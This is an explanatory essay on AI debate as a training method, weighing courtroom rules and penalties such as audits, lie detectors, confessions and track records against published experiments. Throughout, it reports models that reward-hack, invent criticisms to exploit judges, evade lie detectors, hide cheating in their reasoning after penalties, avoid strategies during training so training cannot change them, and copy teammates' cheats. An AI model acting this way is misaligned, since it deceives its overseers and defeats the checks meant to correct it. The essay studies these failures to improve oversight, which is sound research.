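*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. The problems came from 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, all with solutions that a computer could check.

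The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, in percentage points. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change from consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
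| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes were not statistically significant, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues used simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. These false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. False approvals are the right errors to reduce because, during training, they would reward a model for being wrong.

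In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say these judges treated the criticism as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify.

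A jury has some reason to rely on testimony, because the witness has sworn an oath and risks a perjury charge. An AI judge that relies on a critic in the same way has no such assurance, and it also stops checking the claims itself. An opponent can therefore make the judge less careful, which people tend to overlook when they argue that opponents replace penalties.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also didn't train the models to win, and the critic could agree with the proposer. The experiment shows that a well-informed critic can help a judge who checks, but it provides little evidence about critics who benefit from misleading the judge.

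### Training debaters to win

Kenton and colleagues tested that harder case by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a debate, the model wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the model sometimes played Alice, who wrote the solution, and sometimes Bob, who criticised it. Bob's reward was the share of the votes Alice did not win. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure what the model had learned.

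Without an opponent, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. With an opponent, the judge's ability to recognise correct solutions remained about the same for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

That peak was 74.7% on problems the model had not trained on, compared with 72.6% without an opponent. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. On a question with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

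Making the judge weaker led to faster reward hacking, but adding a round in which Alice could reply to Bob made up for it.

This is the best evidence that refutation can partly replace a penalty. The judge never punished anyone after the verdict, yet wrong answers that would have earned a reward without an opponent earned less with one. But Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the opponent to get this result. In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and began to win almost every debate because the judge favoured length, so they limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them, and they acknowledge that a short limit can keep Bob from explaining a real error properly.

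Much of the problem comes from Bob's role. When Alice is right about three quarters of the time, Bob argues against a correct solution in most debates, and he can win those only by convincing the judge of an error that does not exist. He is like a prosecutor who must bring every suspect to trial and earns a bonus for each conviction. In one version, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions but still rewarded him more when the judge rejected them.

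Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the solver, a version of Qwen3, could already solve most of the problems, and that Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, which could explain why it learned to invent them. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so it is not yet clear which difference mattered most.

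Both experiments measured wrong answers, not lies, so neither shows directly whether training made the debaters more or less honest.

### Human and AI judges

An opponent's refutation is useful only if the judge recognises it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

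The researchers had told the debaters not to invent facts, so most of these tricks would not be perjury even if a witness used them under oath, and outside penalties modelled on perjury law would not stop them. However, the danger may be smaller than the experiment suggests. Liu and colleagues used only debates in which the trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the trick, as a trained opponent might have.

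*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever flown commercially. The researchers chose the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Consultancy did not change their accuracy significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

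AI judges had mixed results. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could have been chance. These figures don't prove that people are better at judging arguments, because the AI judges already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve. After a debate, people still got about four in ten two-choice questions wrong.

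The difference matters because courts use human judges and jurors, whereas training a model takes so many verdicts that developers will probably use AI judges for most of them. Adding more AI judges may not help much. When the researchers combined several people's votes, weighting some more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. Judges that share a weakness will tend to make the same mistake, so a debater that learns to exploit that weakness can win all their votes.

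AI judges can also favour a debater for reasons unrelated to the argument. When debaters took turns in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge favoured whichever one spoke second. Once designers know about this bias, they can correct it by having both debaters speak at the same time.

### How courts treat speakers they cannot punish

The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what someone else said outside court to prove that it was true. If a neighbour tells a police officer that he saw Dana break a window, the officer usually can't repeat this at Dana's trial to prove that she did it. The neighbour has to testify in court himself, under oath and cross-examination, and he risks a perjury charge if he lies.

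The rule has exceptions for statements that courts have some other reason to trust. For example, a judge may admit a dead man's statement that he owed someone money, because people rarely say they owe money when they don't.

The hearsay rule covers only statements by people. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, who notes that no American evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI systems and use its existing framework to decide which ones a court should admit.

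In its May report, the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) said that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to evidence from an AI process, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine such a process. This describes a program that compares faces well but an AI debater less well, because an opponent can question the debater and its copies, although nobody can punish them for a false answer.

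The Committee instead compared AI systems with expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid that test by presenting an AI system's conclusion without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the system without knowing how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the system's output.

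The public comment period closed in February 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts already had this problem, especially in criminal cases, while a few commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad.

In May the Committee decided not to move the rule forward and rewrote it. The new draft covers only evidence from artificial intelligence and requires a party to notify its opponent before using it. The party would normally have to call an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of reliability, and some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests.

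Rule 707 is not in force, and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years. In June the Committee's parent body sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

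The draft still shows what some experienced judges and lawyers would want from a speaker that can't be punished. They would normally require either a human expert, who can take an oath and answer questions about the system, or evidence that the system is reliable. They did not think that letting the other side argue against the output was enough.

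## Penalties that could be added to AI debate

Developers choose what an AI debater's reward depends on, so they can penalise lies as well as defeats. In theory, random audits with a large enough penalty would remove the incentive to lie, and a developer can set that penalty far higher than any court could. In experiments, however, rare heavy penalties have worked poorly, and models have learned from some penalties to hide misconduct. Rewarding a model for reporting its own misconduct looks more promising, but the published tests did not involve debaters trained to win.

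### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a lie adds 0.2 to a debater's expected reward, on a scale where a unanimous win is worth 1. The developer audits 1% of debates, which means paying experts to check afterwards whether the debater's statements were true. The experts catch half of the lies in the debates they audit. To deter the lie, the penalty must exceed

**0.2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = 40**

Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 2% of the honest debates they check, an honest debater sometimes pays the penalty too. Lying then raises the chance of being flagged in an audit by 48 percentage points instead of 50, so the penalty must exceed

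**0.2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.48) ≈ 42**

More frequent audits reduce the penalty needed:

| Share of debates audited | Penalty needed if audits never flag honest debates | Penalty needed if they flag 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 42 |
| 5% | 8 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 2 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.42 |

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for an AI system that proposes actions and faces random checks. In its version, a proposer that the auditor catches also loses whatever it gained. Here, that lowers the penalty needed only slightly, from 40 to 39.8.

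The same arithmetic produced a penalty of $40 million for a human litigant, who couldn't pay it. A lawyer can lose only her savings, her career and some years of freedom. By contrast, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats rewards for AI agents as free and unbounded. A developer can set a penalty of 4,000 by entering that number in the training program.

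Mistaken penalties also matter less in AI debate than in court, where a fine that ruins one honest witness is a serious injustice even if it deters many liars. With a penalty of 42, an honest debater would lose an average of only 0.008 per debate.

### Why rare penalties teach slowly

A model can learn from a penalty only if training applies it often enough. Suppose a debater lies in 100 of 10,000 training debates. With 1% audits, the auditors would examine about one of those lies and have an even chance of catching it. They would also wrongly flag about two honest debates. A lie would be 25 times as likely as an honest debate to be penalized, but lies are so rare that most penalties would fall on honest debates. The debater might need a very long training run to learn what the auditors were punishing.

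Common training methods also limit the effect of large penalties. In GRPO, one such method, a language model attempts the same task several times. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) points out that this division weakens heavy penalties, because they also raise the standard deviation.

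For example, suppose a model argues the same question 16 times. Eight attempts contain a lie and earn 0.7, and eight are honest and earn 0.5. If no auditor catches a lie, each lie gets an adjusted score of +1 and each honest attempt gets −1. If an auditor catches one lie, that lie's adjusted score is about −3.9, whether the penalty is 40 or 4,000. At a 1% audit rate, auditors would catch a lie in about 4% of such groups, so training would keep encouraging lies however large the penalty was.

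Developers could skip the division, but a single penalty of 40 might then change the model abruptly. In one experiment, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* used a modest penalty of 2.5 and randomly audited a third of individual answers, but this did not suppress cheating.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested whether frequent small penalties work better than rare large ones. It compared audits of 2%, 5% and 20% of answers, with penalties of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so the audit rate multiplied by the penalty was always 1. Rare audits with large penalties barely improved how often a judge preferred the model's answers (67.2%, compared with 66.6% without audits), although they halved an index of how far the model exploited its reward. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the share of answers the judge preferred by about four percentage points.

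Targeted audits raised the win rate about as much per audit as random ones. Targeting also gave the model a threshold to stay under, and a few more answers than expected fell just below it.

Penalties work better when checking is easy and reliable. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could cheat at a number puzzle only by editing certain files, and a simple comparison of the files revealed any change. Penalising these edits reduced cheating, and the improvement carried over to other programming tasks. The cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of tasks and from 14% to 3% on another. A developer cannot use such a comparison to find out whether a debater's account of a medical trial is false.

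### Auditing what the judge could not see

AI debate is meant for questions that a judge can't answer alone, so an auditor needs some advantage over the judge. Expert auditors might spend a week reading all the sources, run an experiment, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. Some questions will still be too hard to audit. If a debater can recognise them, it can learn to be honest only on questions auditors can check.

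Auditors would also find it easier to establish that a statement is false than that the debater knew it was false. Suppose the penalty is 40, so each false statement reduces the debater's reward by 0.2 on average. A debater that is 70% sure of a useful claim then faces an expected penalty of 0.06 for making it. If the claim would otherwise add only 0.05 to its expected reward, the debater does better by leaving it out, even though it is probably true. Letting debaters say how sure they are, and penalising only overconfidence, would reduce this problem.

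*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) identifies a related problem in audits of models that report what influenced their answers. If the auditor mainly checks the factors the model calls important, the model can avoid these checks by naming none. Rewarding the model for each factor it names removes this incentive but encourages it to invent factors. An audit that looks only for false statements would likewise push debaters towards omissions and true but misleading statements, which are also the safest ways to deceive a court.

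Bergemann and colleagues describe a way to penalise false reports without discovering the truth. In a simple version of their example, two AI inspectors examine a batch of parts that is equally likely to be good or bad. Neither sees a defect if the batch is good, and exactly one does if it is bad. Both prefer the batch to pass.

The inspectors' reward depends on how well each one's report predicts the other's. An inspector who has seen a defect knows that the other has not. If the other is honest, reporting the defect earns an average score of 1 and hiding it earns 0.78. The developer can scale up these scores until the difference is larger than anything the inspector gains by getting a bad batch passed.

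However, honesty is not the only stable outcome. If one inspector always reports a defect and the other never does, neither can improve its score by changing, even though their reports reveal nothing about the parts. The developer also has to know how closely the inspectors' observations are related. Two copies of one model could share a mistake, and each would then be rewarded for confirming it.

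### Lie detectors

A lie detector for a language model checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception. It takes little enough compute to run on every statement, which would avoid the problem of rare audits. However, a model trained against the detector may learn to fool it.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with about 65,000 examples of truthful and deceptive answers. In one example, an app's internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

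The researchers assigned a value of 2 to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth, and −1 to a lie that it caught. A lie chosen at random would therefore score higher on average than the truth only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. Yet when they trained a model using GRPO with a detector that caught 57% of lies, the model lied in 93% of its answers. Random lies would have averaged about 0.3, less than the truth, but the model had learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

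Three conditions made honesty more likely:

- **A better detector.** With one that caught 95% of lies, the model lied in only 8% of its answers.
- **Less experimentation.** A method called DPO, which learns from answers written in advance, led to lies in 15% of answers with a detector that caught 82%.
- **A stronger pull towards the original model.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large penalty for departing from the original, mostly honest model reduced lying almost to zero. With a small penalty, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed.

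These results suggest that the catch rate in the audit example would not stay at 50%. If a debater learned which lies the auditors missed and the rate fell to 5%, the penalty needed would rise from 42 to 667. Debate training is especially vulnerable to this problem because debaters improve by trying out their own arguments. Replacing GRPO with DPO would therefore give up much of the benefit.

Cundy and Gleave used models with at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the information given to the model, so a detector trained on such lies might miss an accurate but misleading answer.

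Evasion isn't inevitable, however. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained a model on number puzzles and told it not to read a file containing the target number. Using the model's internal activity as part of the training signal suppressed cheating, and the effect carried over to chess puzzles the model had not trained on. Removing the attempts that a monitor flagged worked in only one of three training runs.

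### Rewarding confessions

Another approach rewards a model for admitting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that first answers a request and then, when asked, reports whether it followed its instructions. A separate reward depends only on the honesty of this report. Admitting to a lie or a shortcut does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

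In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all cases, including those without misconduct. If the model misbehaved in half of them, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misconduct.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is often the easiest way to earn the confession reward. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a false solution, so cheating earns more reward on average. Afterwards, the model may find it easy to show how it cheated. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time and a false one only half the time, the model earns more on average by confessing honestly, even after cheating in its answer.

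They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of particular lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. During training, the judge became worse at spotting these failures, but the model admitted them more often, and eventually nearly every time, even though the same weak judge graded its confessions.

This is encouraging for debate, where the judge is also easy to mislead. But the tests mostly gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, and little reason to lie in its confession, so they are better evidence that a model can describe its own misconduct than that it will do so when it has a reason to hide it. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, such as not noticing a mistake.

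Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether models that did have secret goals would admit them. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when others were much cheaper, and told it not to reveal the goal. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret goal, but afterwards it nearly always admitted the goal and almost never confessed to one it did not have.

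However, the pressure to hide the goal came from an instruction, and a debater that had won thousands of debates by concealing facts might have a stronger habit to overcome.

Confessions would have to stay separate from the debate, because a debater who admitted a lie before the judge voted would lose. That separation would let a debater lie, win, admit the lie and collect the rewards for both winning and confessing, so confessions would not deter lying. The developer would still learn from them which rules or judges reward lies. But if the developer discarded every debate in which the winner confessed, unconfessed lies would remain in the training data and continue to shape the model.

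### Penalties that teach concealment

Like the lawyers who covered up fake citations, models can learn to hide misconduct that brings a penalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

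If these measures can be combined, the model did not mention 11 of every 100 cheats at the start. For every 100 cheats at the start, there were 126 by the end, and the model did not mention 46 of them. Unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. This was a small run and not part of the training of any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same.

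Penalising only a debater's final output may still affect its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, trained a small model on text puzzles and penalised it for using certain words in its final output, and the model's reasoning also became less revealing. One explanation is that innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, so training reinforces both.

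A developer who penalises lies in a debater's speeches could lose useful evidence from the debater's private reasoning. As a precaution, the developer could keep some checks out of training so that the debater doesn't learn how to satisfy them.

Penalties may also have to change as the debater changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, repeatedly looking for new tricks and penalising them as they appeared. This kept the tricks from spreading to most answers. The method could not catch a trick before the model used it, or one that left no sign in the model's writing.

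*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are much less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news if testers can detect cheating that the models do not mention. Otherwise, the lower count could partly reflect better concealment.

A penalty also has no effect on a lie the debater never tells during training. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a model that avoids certain strategies in training so that training can't change those strategies. They say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. They propose continuing to train the model after release and using it only where a few mistakes would do little damage.

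### Track records

A judge could also see how often each debater had passed earlier audits. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026), an economic model that has nothing to do with AI debate, uses a formula that would work here:

**(audits passed + 1) ÷ (audits completed + 2)**

A new debater would start at 50% and reach 90% if it passed its first eight audits. If auditors checked 1% of debates, eight audits would take about 800 debates. Training would have changed the debater many times by then, so its record would partly describe earlier versions.

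Two copies of one model would share a record, so the developer would need to train separate debaters and reward each for its results over a series of debates. Suppose a lie raises a debater's reward by 0.2 now, but the damaged record lowers it by 0.03 in each of the next ten debates. A debater trained to maximise its total reward would avoid the lie, but one trained on each verdict separately would still tell it. Near the end of the series, lying would again increase the total reward, just as it can benefit a lawyer about to retire. A debater could also build a good record on easy questions and then exploit the judge's trust on an important one.

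Showing the record to other debaters could also lead them to copy the misconduct in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, but agents could see their teammates' earlier work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated too. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

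The rejected cheats may have served as instructions, since they showed agents how to pass a test that honest work could not pass. The agents did not learn from rewards during the experiments, so the result does not show that penalties fail in training. But it suggests that developers should not expect examples of punished lies to be enough to deter debaters from lying.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better. One warning that pointed out the faulty test and the rule against cheating reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat the system had accepted.

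### Penalties on the developer

A court might order the developer of an AI debater to compensate someone the debater deceived, though it can't imprison the debater. Customers might also switch to another company. These losses would affect the model's behaviour only if they led the developer to change its training or how people used it.

A law firm that fears for its reputation can supervise its partners in a similar way, and a developer has more control because it can retrain the model. But the developer will weigh the cost of audits. If it runs a million training debates and each audit costs $200, auditing 1% of them would cost $2 million and auditing 20% would cost $40 million. A developer that expected to lose $5 million in lawsuits and sales because of dishonest debaters might pay only for the 1% audits, even though more frequent audits are likely to work much better.

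The threat of lost sales encourages honesty only if customers want honest debaters. An engineering company that uses debate to check its bridge designs will want to know about errors, but a customer that buys a debater to win arguments may prefer one that lies persuasively, at least until someone discovers the lies.

If the law made developers liable only for deception they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for it, like a lawyer who avoids asking her client what happened. Requiring audits, or holding developers responsible for deception they could reasonably have found, would reduce that incentive.

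### Excluding arguments instead of punishing them

Under evidence law, judges can stop some misleading arguments without punishing anyone. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will mislead the jury, cause unfair prejudice or waste time. For example, a prosecutor might have to leave out a gruesome photograph if it would anger jurors without helping them decide who committed the crime.

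Training could teach debaters to follow similar rules, or a mediator could enforce them before the judge reads the debate. Training needs some signal that an argument broke the rules, so it shares many of the problems of other penalties. A forbidden argument becomes useless as soon as a mediator removes it, because it can't influence the verdict. The mediator could remove quotations that don't match their source, appeals to the debater's own expertise, or unnecessary jargon without knowing which side is right.

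A mediator could cut off explanations of real errors, as could the word limit that Kenton and colleagues placed on their critic. If the mediator were an AI model, debaters might also learn to get misleading arguments past it.

Courts made their rules to guard against the weaknesses of human jurors, so developers would need to find out what misleads their own judges. An AI judge might be unmoved by a gruesome photograph but favour whichever debater spoke second, and a mediator can't correct that bias by removing arguments.
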